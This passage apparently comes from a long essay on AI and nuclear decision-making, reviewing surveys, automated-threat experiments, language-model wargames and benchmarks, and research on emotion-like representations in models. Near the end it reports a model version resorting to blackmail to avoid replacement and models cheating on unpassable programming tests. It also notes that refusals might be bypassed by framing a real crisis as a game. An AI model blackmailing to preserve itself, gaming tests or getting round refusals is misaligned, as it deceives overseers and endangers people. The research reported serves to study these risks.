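But two very different death tolls could get similar support without numbing. Someone who rejects nuclear weapons on principle will refuse both bombs, and someone who cares nothing for Iranian civilians will accept both. The square-root rule can't explain why more than a fifth of respondents chose a nuclear strike to save 100 soldiers. Those soldiers would count as only 20 in the calculation above, far below 316, so something else, such as a wish to punish, must have influenced these respondents.

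Later in the survey, everyone could choose the ground war, the smaller bomb or the larger bomb. Among those who had first seen only the larger bomb, support for it fell from 27.6 to 5.1 percent. People could evidently tell the two death tolls apart when they saw them together. But 169 people in this group switched from the ground war to the smaller bomb, which one of them described as "kind of like a bargain", so support for using some nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 percent.

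Adding the larger bomb for people who had started with the smaller one barely changed support for a nuclear strike, which went from 31.6 to 32.2 percent. People became more willing to use nuclear weapons when they had rejected an extreme option and then received a milder one, so the danger depends on the order of the options as well as the contrast between them.

### Too little feeling and too much information

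Slovic and Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, apply these findings to AI in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in 2026. They worry less about a machine that launches missiles than about leaders who are still formally in charge but receive machine-made warnings, images and interpretations faster than they can absorb them.

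Some of that information may be false, but accurate information can be dangerous too. In their example, an AI system correctly detects that missile launchers are moving, and a worried official sees this as possible preparation for an attack. Respondents in the 2024 survey had exact death tolls, and many still gave 2 million deaths little more weight than 100,000. Slovic and Lin conclude that better data alone can't make a leader weigh suffering properly. They add that in a crisis it is easy to picture saving troops, but harder to picture starvation and ruined farmland years later.

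Nobody in the survey received information from an AI system, so it did not test the argument linking numbing to AI. The finding about added options is relevant to machine advisers, because whoever draws up the list of options can influence the choice. Slovic and Lin make a similar point about a Pentagon review intended to give the president more nuclear options.

Numbing also complicates the case for removing emotion. Hill and Gerras object that feelings distort judgment, but numbing is a shortage of feeling, so making a leader calmer would not correct it. A computer can register that 2 million is twenty times 100,000 without feeling anything, but neither number will affect its decisions unless its designers program it to take them into account.

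*Why Don't We Take Nuclear Weapons Seriously?* (Galchen, 2025) revisits *Preventing Nuclear War*, a 1981 essay in the Bulletin by Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who advised both sides during the Iran hostage crisis. Fisher wanted a president to feel what a launch would mean, so he proposed placing the launch codes in a capsule next to a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would accompany the president carrying a butcher knife, and the president would have to kill the volunteer with his own hands before he could fire nuclear weapons.

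Fisher wrote that friends in the Pentagon were horrified and said that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgment. One said, "He might never push the button." Fisher thought a president who could not kill one man should not be able to kill millions at a distance. But his friends' reaction points to a real drawback, since an enemy who expected the president to shrink from the killing would have less reason to fear retaliation.

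### A threat from Putin or from a computer

In *Delegating Destruction*, published in *International Organization*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) used three experiments on British people to test whether automation solves that problem for a country making threats.

The story is set in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and elsewhere in Europe as soon as NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order.

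Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat, which measures its credibility. To test whether the threat works, the survey also asked if they would support British strikes despite it.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sample** | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| **Versions each person read** | One | One | Both, in random order |
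| **Effect of automation on the estimated chance of nuclear use** | 12.3 points higher | Higher | None (about 39% for both versions) |
| **Effect on support for defying the threat** | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| **Effect on the estimated chance of an accidental launch** | More than 13 points higher | Higher | None that was statistically significant |

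In the first experiment, 20 percent of the public strongly opposed defying the automated threat, against 10.9 percent for the threat Putin controlled. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent supported defiance, depending on the version. The text in this experiment stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later experiments because it might have exaggerated the effect.

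The theory is that automation makes a threat more believable, and that people back down because they believe it. Only the first experiment clearly supports both steps. In the second, people found the automated threat more believable but weren't clearly more willing to give in. The MPs were more willing to give in to the automated threat, although they didn't think it made a launch more likely.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in control, since nobody can bargain with it, and may have backed down to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought that giving in to an unprecedented automatic system would be easier to justify to voters. Both are plausible, but neither was part of the original theory. The 9-point difference also amounts to about ten of the 117 MPs. Each MP saw both versions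 and could have guessed what the researchers were comparing, although earlier research suggests this seldom distorts results much.

Schwartz and Horowitz summarize their findings less carefully for a wider audience in War on the Rocks. They write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, without separating the MPs from the public. Their journal article calls the evidence "somewhat inconsistent" and says the MPs' answers on credibility suggest only limited incentives to automate.

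Automation might harm the threatening country if it alarmed people enough to rearm. In the first experiment, however, the automated threat did not significantly increase the public's sense of threat, support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament, compared with the threat Putin controlled. Both threats alarmed people so much that there was little room for an increase. The preprint also compares the automated threat with a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz found that the automated threat raised all three measures among the public relative to that warning. Much of this reaction may therefore come from the explicit nuclear threat, whether a person or a machine controls the launch.

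The public's fear of an accident may make the target of a threat more willing to give in, but it is also a reason for the threatening country's leaders not to switch the system on.

These experiments compare control by a machine with control by a man, so they don't isolate the effect of emotion. Respondents may have expected Putin to hold back out of fear or cool calculation, or because his generals would refuse. They also know from the story that the system is on, which a government in a real crisis would have trouble verifying.

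### From answers to decisions

Surveys are better at showing how changing a detail of a story affects people's answers than at predicting how many people would really choose an option. If respondents exaggerate their toughness equally in both versions of a story, the exaggeration cancels out when researchers compare the two, but it still inflates individual figures such as the 56 percent who preferred to bomb an Iranian city.

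Public opinion can influence the leaders who decide whether to order nuclear strikes. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an experiment in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when they learned that the public favoured it. They also cite an analysis of 162 pairs of experiments, which found that elites and the public generally respond in the same way when a detail of the scenario changes. But other studies have found that elites and the public differ greatly in their overall support for using nuclear weapons, so a survey of the public is a poor guide to how often leaders would choose to use them.

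Respondents also answer in safety. They may be angry at an imaginary enemy, but they are not afraid of dying and will never see the victims. In that respect their choices resemble the detached decisions that advocates of machines recommend, yet up to half of them still chose a nuclear strike, so detachment alone evidently does not produce restraint. No leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, which might mean that real responsibility brings a dread that questionnaires cannot reproduce. It might equally mean that leaders feared retaliation or the loss of allies, risks that the survey about Iran left out.

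Harry Truman is the only US president to have used nuclear weapons. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman thought wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible". Unlike many survey respondents, Truman was moved by a death toll of that size, but only after two cities had been destroyed. His horror also did not extend to every kind of bombing, since American aircraft carried out large conventional raids on Japan on 14 August, hours before the surrender.

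## Crisis simulations played by language models

Crisis simulations can show how one choice leads to the next, which surveys can't do because they stop after one answer. Players make a series of choices and see how the others respond. The players have usually been people, but researchers can now use language models, which write out reasons for each move and can play many more games than any group of officials.

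### Two studies from 2024

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues built an early crisis simulation for *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Their policy brief for HAI, a Stanford AI institute, describes simulations in which copies of a single model led eight countries. They tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack.

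All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Peaceful actions still outnumbered escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), and nuclear attacks were rare.

Elbaum and Panter (2025) note in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that GPT-4-Base escalated more than the other four models. It was also the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model toward the answers that human raters prefer. The other four had no more human fear than GPT-4-Base did, so their relative restraint probably came from this training.

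In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when details of the scenario changed. But the game had no nuclear options, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, so it can't show whether experts would have been slower than models to use nuclear weapons.

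### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne had earlier doubted that machines could gauge intentions well. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he put three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, in charge of simulated nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

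The two fictional states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has more warheads and a cautious young president. State Beta has a much larger army and a leader whom the instructions describe as unpredictable and dramatic. On every turn, each model goes through three steps:

1. It assesses the situation, its own abilities and how far it can believe its opponent.
2. It predicts the opponent's next action.
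3. It announces an intention and privately chooses an action, which need not match the announcement.

Both sides choose at the same time and see each other's announcements only after the turn is over, so announcements build a record of each side's honesty but give no immediate warning. The 30 possible actions run from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each action a number that the models could not see. All-out conventional war is 100, a limited nuclear strike is 450 and total nuclear war is 1,000.

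The side that chooses the more extreme action generally gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points wins the game. The nuclear part of the scale begins with an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Each action in that part has a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally moving up by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knows about it.

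In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic attack on the other's homeland. Total nuclear war occurred three times. Losing models sometimes reduced the violence, but no model ever chose any of the eight actions that conceded something, even symbolically. The mildest action they chose, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9 percent of actions.

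Payne writes in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), an article for King's College London, that the models showed "little sense of horror or revulsion" at all-out nuclear war. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), he calls them "sanguine" about crossing the nuclear threshold.

The 95 percent figure may overstate how often the models chose to use nuclear weapons. Payne's scale places two threats, a threat to attack cities and a final warning, above a limited nuclear strike, so a count of everything at 450 or higher includes them. It also includes actions that an accident pushed past 450. Claude described one of its threats against cities as "staying below actual nuclear use".

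Payne also found that nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included announcements and deployments as well as strikes. For actions at 450 or higher, the main text gives 18 percent and the appendix gives 14 percent, or 4 cases out of 28. These figures would be more useful for judging deterrence if they were compared with the rate for conventional actions. If opponents backed down after only 10 percent of conventional actions, for example, nuclear threats would look fairly effective. The rules also discouraged backing down, because the less extreme side usually lost territory.

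The three models bargained differently. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but once it was choosing nuclear options, it went further than announced more than half the time. Gemini did what it announced only half the time and described its unpredictability as an asset, much as Nixon had. It won 4 of its 12 games against the other models, while Claude won 8.

### What restraint cost GPT-5.2

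Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the models knew that the game would end after 12, 15 or 20 turns. GPT-5.2 played the two kinds of game very differently:

| | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Results against other models** | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| **Median of its highest action in each game** | 175 | 900 |
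| **Share of games in which it reached 450** | 17% | 100% |

An action with a value of 175 means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. A median of 900 falls between threatening the enemy's cities and giving a final warning before attacking them.

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately but still held back. Its opponents learned that they could escalate without much risk. Under a deadline, the same reputation helped it. In one 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to winning on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic attack and won.

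These results seem to offer only limited support for the claim that hesitation loses, because only four games were open-ended and Payne scored territory, not lives. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and after 40 turns the leader was less than half a point ahead. The models reached tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, so this must have been the exception. The two players avoided disaster because both showed restraint, whereas a player who showed it alone was at a disadvantage.

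Caution could also succeed against a different model. In one scenario, each side receives intelligence that the other is about to launch a nuclear attack, and a warning in its instructions that the side that hesitates faces "total annihilation". Claude noted that the intelligence had significant gaps and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. Gemini de-escalated in response, and Claude later built up pressure and won. In another game with the same scenario, Gemini chose total nuclear war on turn 4.

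The deadlines mattered because no turns followed them. They did not rush the models as an approaching missile rushes an officer, because the game waited for their answers. In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was losing on the 15th and final turn. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", chose a limited nuclear strike and won. It had nothing to gain by waiting, and the game ended before its opponent could retaliate. A real government that used a nuclear weapon on the day a mining permit expired would still have to deal with the consequences.

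The scenarios with deadlines also used more alarming language. In one, the models read that, with their regime facing destruction, "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the story. But he reports that in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, before the deadline was binding, GPT-5.2 held back despite the warning about annihilation, so the wording alone may not explain the change.

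GPT-5.2 had a strong preference for restraint, but the prospect of certain defeat could outweigh it, so the preference was not a moral constraint in the sense used here. When it chose several tactical nuclear strikes in one game, it still restricted them to military targets and avoided population centres.

### Total war by accident

Payne's paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5.2 chose total nuclear war. Four footnotes say it did. According to the main text and some other footnotes, it chose a final warning in one game and tactical strikes in another, and the accident rule turned both into total war. The main text is more likely to be right because it gives the original choices and quotes reasoning that fits them. If so, Gemini made the only deliberate choice of total war in the tournament.

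A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games. It objects that these accidents could only make an action more extreme. Real accidents can also make an action less extreme, as the blocked stairway on submarine B-59 may have done. The post also points out that both accidental wars ended the game before the model could respond.

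Claude never reached total war, but that may have been partly luck. It chose to threaten enemy cities about ten times, and an accidental escalation of two or three steps from there would have started a total war. If accidents of one, two and three steps were equally likely, the chance of at least one total war in ten such choices would be 29 to 65 percent.

### A benchmark without a winner

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, published in August 2026, reported calmer results. Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) and the company Scale AI asked models to advise countries rather than play against each other. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

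The benchmark varied the country receiving the advice and some of the wording, and asked each of eight models every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it most often, in 1.9 percent of answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model.

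The same model often gave different answers to the same question. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed for only 43 percent of prompts. For 24 percent, some answers recommended a nuclear option and others a non-nuclear one. A general who asked only once could mistake a chance answer for the model's usual one. This variation also weakens conclusions from Payne's tournament, which had 21 games across three models and seven scenarios and so could repeat few of its conditions.

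The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. Averaged across models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of recommendations to North Korea and about 10 percent of those to the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine, so Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias.

### Why the results differ so much

Part of the gap arises because Payne's study counts games and the benchmark counts individual answers. Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average, which gave the two players about 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 percent of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include at least one. A model as restrained as those in the benchmark could therefore produce nuclear strikes in almost half of such games. Choices in a crisis aren't independent, because a strike by one side can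 provoke another, so the real figure could be higher.

The rules matter too. In Payne's game, a model gained territory by escalating further than its opponent, and one that held back while its opponent escalated moved closer to defeat. The benchmark had no score, so a model lost nothing by recommending no escalation. Payne's models also had a record of their opponent's earlier escalations and broken announcements, whereas each benchmark question was independent of the others.

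Alarming wording by itself had a smaller effect in the benchmark. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The change was not statistically significant for the other five models. GPT-5.2 changed far more under Payne's deadlines, although a couple of sentences may have less influence than an entire scenario.

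*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) reports an even more peaceful result from a different design. A language model proposed moves in a simplified Cuban missile crisis and estimated how good each outcome would be for each side. A program then worked backward from the outcomes to find each side's best move. Over 60 runs, 93 percent of the paths ended in de-escalation. The model had probably read how the real crisis ended, and the method chose moves by looking ahead to their consequences.

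### Fewer than fifty words

If a model escalates because it lacks feeling, a short instruction should make little difference. Elbaum and Panter tested several instructions in a simplified version of Rivera's game, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran each version ten times and scored each action on a scale from −2, for steps such as peace talks, to 60, for a nuclear attack.

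| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| **Brief advice on how escalation happens** | 8% |
| **Instruction to consider how to meet objectives without provoking adversaries** | 28% |
| **Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate** | 57% |
| **Less randomness in the model's output** | 38% to 48% |

Each instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. The model took about six nuclear actions across ten simulations of the unmodified game, and none with the instruction to consider de-escalation.

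Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, since it covers one small model and does not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A country that always gave in would score very well, but GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against another model because of its restraint. A user who wanted escalation could presumably also push a model toward it with a few words.

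### Asking in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested several later models and changed only the language. The model advises a nuclear-armed state competing for a resource. Its opponent has no nuclear weapons, so a launch guarantees victory with no risk of retaliation. The instructions don't mention civilians or morality. Touchent varied whether the state was losing, level or comfortably ahead before the final move, and ran each version 30 times.

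| Share of runs ending in a launch (English / Japanese) | Losing | Level | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| **Gemini Pro 3.1** | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

Claude Opus 4.6 behaved somewhat as GPT-5.2 had in Payne's tournament. In English, it never launched when its state was level or ahead, but it launched in 90 percent of runs when nothing else could prevent defeat. Four other models launched in most runs whatever the language, as did GPT-5.2.

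Touchent then separated the language of the question from the language of the reasoning. When the prompt was in English and the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs if told to reason in English and 37 percent if told to reason in Japanese. Without the instruction to write out all its analysis in English, the rate was 40 percent, so the instruction itself had a large effect.

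Touchent suggests that Japanese words connected with the atomic bombings may lead the models to consider victims. This is hard to check without the training data, and no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. In Gemini's Japanese reasoning, the launch was unnecessary, not immoral, so Japanese may influence models differently.

### Does missing emotion explain the results?

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these tests:

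| Test | GPT-5.2's situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Jensen and colleagues** | Advises a named country, with no score | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| **Payne, open-ended** | Leads a state against an armed rival | Reached 450 in 17% of games |
| **Payne, with deadlines** | The same, with a fixed end | Reached 450 in 100% of games |
| **Touchent** | Must win against a defenceless opponent | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |

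GPT-5.2's results range from almost never to almost always across these tests. A lack of emotion can't explain that range, because any feeling GPT-5.2 lacks was missing in every test, but differences in the rules, the story and the way of counting can. Models also differ from one another under the same rules, which points to training as well, since none of them has a human body or human fears.

A lack of emotion could still make models more willing in general to use nuclear weapons. Payne raises this possibility, noting that intense fear underpinned how Kennedy and Khrushchev responded to the Cuban missile crisis. He also suggests that the nuclear taboo may be weaker among people than it seems, because it has so rarely been severely tested. We can't tell from his tournament which explanation is right, because no people played the same game. Many Americans chose a nuclear strike in surveys,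 so some people might also have used nuclear weapons in the game if the rules rewarded it.

Training texts may also explain why the models left concessions unused. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, observe that the best-known books on nuclear strategy mostly cover threats and resolve, and much less often how to accept a defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model that learned from these sources could sound bolder than the officials who wrote them. Panda and Reddie admit that nobody can be sure how models weigh such material, but their explanation does not depend on emotion.

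Training on human feedback may make models less willing to escalate. Payne thinks it had this effect on GPT-5.2, though he can't prove it without access to OpenAI's methods. Panda and Reddie say he blames the training for escalation, but he links it to restraint in his paper. Rivera's study fits Payne's view, since GPT-4-Base, which had no such training, chose severe actions more often than the other models.

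The models were also playing roles. When Gemini described its style as "intuitive with bravado", it was repeating the instructions for Beta's leader. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is good evidence that the models differ, but the roles and the Cold War setting could still have made all of them more aggressive.

Nothing was at stake for anyone in these games. People in a wargame also know that no one will die, but they bring professional experience and may worry about what colleagues will think. For that reason, Panda and Reddie argue that games between models show how models behave but are weak evidence of how leaders would. The artificial setting may also change the models' behaviour. Touchent presented the choice as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The models may therefore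 be more willing to launch in a game than to recommend a strike in a real crisis, or a user may be able to get past a refusal by calling a real crisis a game.

Moral language in the reasoning was associated with restraint, even though the instructions contained no such language. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and the prompt was in English, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning included moral words, such as "genocide" or "civilians", and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent compiled the word list after reading the answers and can't tell whether the words influenced the choice, because the model produces its reasoning and decision together.

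## Whether AI models are free of emotion-like influences

The case for handing decisions to machines rests on the assumption that nothing like fear or anger affects what they do. This assumption is safe for most machines that have beaten people in contests. The "regret" in Libratus and the "guilt" in Arkin's robot design were numbers calculated by a formula. A programmer could give a trading algorithm a rule that imitates panic, such as selling everything after one loss, but anyone who can read the program can find the rule and delete it.

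Programs that learn by playing against themselves are harder to inspect. KataGo, for example, has an odd weakness that nobody programmed into it. But these programs learn only from wins and losses, so they don't learn to imitate frightened or angry people.

Language models have emotion-like influences because they learn by predicting human writing. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so a model predicts better if its internal activity represents the customer's mood. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that this kind of activity also affects a model's behavior.

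### Finding 171 emotion representations

The researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes their method while repeating it on another model:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding".
2. Claude wrote 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all, conveying the emotion without naming it.
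3. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers.
4. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its stories and subtracted the average over all the stories.
5. They removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

To check that the emotion representations tracked more than emotional words, the researchers gave the model messages in which a user said he had taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol. Only the dose changed between messages. As it rose toward a deadly amount, the "afraid" representation became more active and the "calm" one less active. This resembles integral emotion, because the activity depended on the danger in the decision itself.

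Researchers can also change the activity while the model is working, which they call steering:

new activity = ordinary activity + strength × emotion representation

A positive strength pushes the model's activity toward what it was during stories about that emotion, and a negative strength pushes it away. If the model then behaves differently, the change in activity caused the difference.

### Blackmail and cheating

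In one test, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In scenarios like this, it used blackmail 22 percent of the time. Anthropic says the released version rarely does so.

A language model resorted to blackmail more often when researchers strengthened "desperate" and less often when they strengthened "calm". Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the rate rose to 72 percent when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and weakened "calm", and fell to zero when they did the reverse.

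The researchers also gave the model programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. "Desperate" became more active after each failure and peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem. Strengthening "desperate" increased this kind of cheating, and strengthening "calm" reduced it. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated more and its reasoning contained outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened "desperate", cheating rose by just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. An officer who judged such a system by its tone could miss the increase in cheating.

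Moderately strengthening "angry" made blackmail more common, but strengthening it a lot led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which left it with nothing to threaten to reveal. Weakening "nervous" also made blackmail more common, and Anthropic compares this to removing the model's hesitation. If that reading is right, one of the influences that advocates of machines hope to avoid was restraining the model.

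### Concepts or emotions?

Anthropic states that none of this shows whether language models feel anything. It calls the patterns "functional emotions", meaning that they influence a model's behaviour somewhat as emotions influence a person's.

Goldenberg and Gross, psychologists at Harvard and Stanford, think that even this claims too much. In their view, an emotion helps a person interpret a situation and reorganises how the mind works. When people are frightened, their attention narrows, they decide faster and their bodies prepare to act. Claude's representations partly serve to interpret a situation, but the network goes through the same fixed sequence of computations whichever representation is active. The researchers may therefore have found Claude's concept of fear and not a state of fear. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that steering cannot show which they found,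 because a model uses concepts to predict text, so changing a concept should change the text in either case.

For someone deciding whether to trust a model with a decision, whether an influence is called an emotion matters less than its effect. A concept of desperation that makes a model more likely to blackmail is a hazard even if the model doesn't feel desperate. The objection is stronger for the claim about speed, because it implies that the concept "afraid" would not hurry a model as fear hurries a person. But Goldenberg and Gross base this on the network's design and do not measure it, and a model that writes out its reasoning can vary how much it writes before it answers.

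In Claude, the representations differ most along a line from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and positions on it correlate at 0.81 with people's ratings of the same words. Researchers have since found similar structure in other models. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.72 in a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had only learned to predict text, which suggests that the structure comes from human writing and not from later training as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models.

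The evidence for a second dimension, from calm to excited emotions, is weaker. Hollowell's correlation of 0.67 almost matched Claude's 0.66, but it depended on using all 171 words and the later layers of the network, so he did not count the finding as replicated. Van der Ben and colleagues got correlations above 0.4 with one set of stories and no higher than about 0.2 with another. Neither replication included steering, so the blackmail and cheating results still come only from one company's study of its own model.

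### Angry models at the card table

The desperation in those tests came from the situation the model faced. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested incidental emotion using the Iowa Gambling Task, which has two good decks and two bad ones. Before playing, a model wrote a short scene to evoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety without naming it. The researchers then put the scene into the conversation as the model's own situation.

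Four fairly small models, GPT-oss-20b, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, each played in three set-ups. In the first, the model saw only the results so far. In the second, it also reasoned briefly before each choice, and in the third, it kept notes on what it had learned. Each model played 18 games per emotional condition in each set-up.

On average, emotion made no significant difference to how well the models chose. In the human experiment that Ho and colleagues followed, happy players improved faster than sad ones early in the game.

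Anger did change how some models explored. Ho and colleagues measured this with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the usual spread between games. In the set-up that supplied only past results, anger had these effects on how many different decks a model tried in its first ten choices:

| Model | Effect of anger (d) |
|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | −0.87 |
| **Qwen3-4B** | −0.85 |
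| **GPT-oss-20b** | +0.33 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | +0.56 |

Anger also made Qwen2.5-7B start repeating one deck about 11 rounds sooner (d = −1.29) and made GPT-oss-20b start later (d = +0.85). Neither change reliably made the next choices better or worse.

Ho and colleagues also conclude that anger makes models less sensitive to penalties, but the evidence is thin. Angry players that began badly switched to the good decks more slowly, though the pattern was significant only for GPT-oss-20b. The overall null result is also weak, because a test with 18 games on each side would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation about 70 percent of the time.

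### Steering in seven strategic games

The Iowa task is not a strategic decision, because the cards do not respond to the player. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, used seven strategic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game. They set the games in scenes from the board game Diplomacy, the computer game StarCraft II and ordinary workplaces. Their 23 models were very small, with at most about 4 billion parameters.

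They derived representations of six emotions from people's descriptions of real events and steered each model toward them. They then measured how far its decision moved as a share of the possible range. If a player could offer anything from $0 to $10 and steering moved its offer from $4 to $6, the shift would be 0.2. A second score counted movement as positive when it went in the direction that research on people predicts, and negative when it went the other way. As a control, they also steered with random patterns. The ranges below cover each model's average when it answered without written reasoning:

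| | Emotion representations | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| **Size of the shift** | 0.09 to 0.37 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| **Shift in the expected human direction** | 0.00 to 0.07 | −0.005 to 0.003 |

Random patterns changed decisions as much as emotions did, so most of the change came from disrupting a small model's activity, whatever the patterns represented. Only the small shift in the human direction seems to be due to emotion. The Claude result is harder to explain as disruption, because steering in opposite directions moved the blackmail rate in opposite directions.

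The models' choices shifted most like people's when they had to accept or reject an offer in the ultimatum game, where one model's shift in the expected direction reached 0.33. In the escalation game, an auction in which bidders keep going to avoid losing what they have already bid, several models shifted slightly in the direction opposite to the one expected.

Lin and colleagues found that in 18 of the 23 models, decisions shifted more when the model wrote out its reasoning first, perhaps because an early bias had more text to build up in.

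Fear matters most to the military argument, but this study measured it poorly. The researchers steered Qwen2.5 models at 88 layers and asked them to name their current emotion. Steering toward anger made "anger" the most likely answer at up to 29 layers, while steering toward fear made "fear" the most likely answer at no more than 7.

### Gains, losses and the fear of gambling

Loss aversion would be a more direct sign that models had picked up a human bias. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had nine models choose between a sure amount and an even gamble. They used the choices to estimate λ, the weight a loss carries relative to an equal gain. λ is about 2 in people and ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 in the models.

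The earlier coin flip, which wins $15 or loses $10, is worth 7.5 − 5λ to a player, so a typical person refuses it but a model with a λ of 1 accepts. Even at a λ of 1.59, its value is only slightly negative, at −0.45. Five of the nine models took a gamble at least 94 percent of the time when it had a higher expected value than the sure amount. When the expected values were equal, most models usually took the sure amount, so they were mildly risk averse but not very loss averse.

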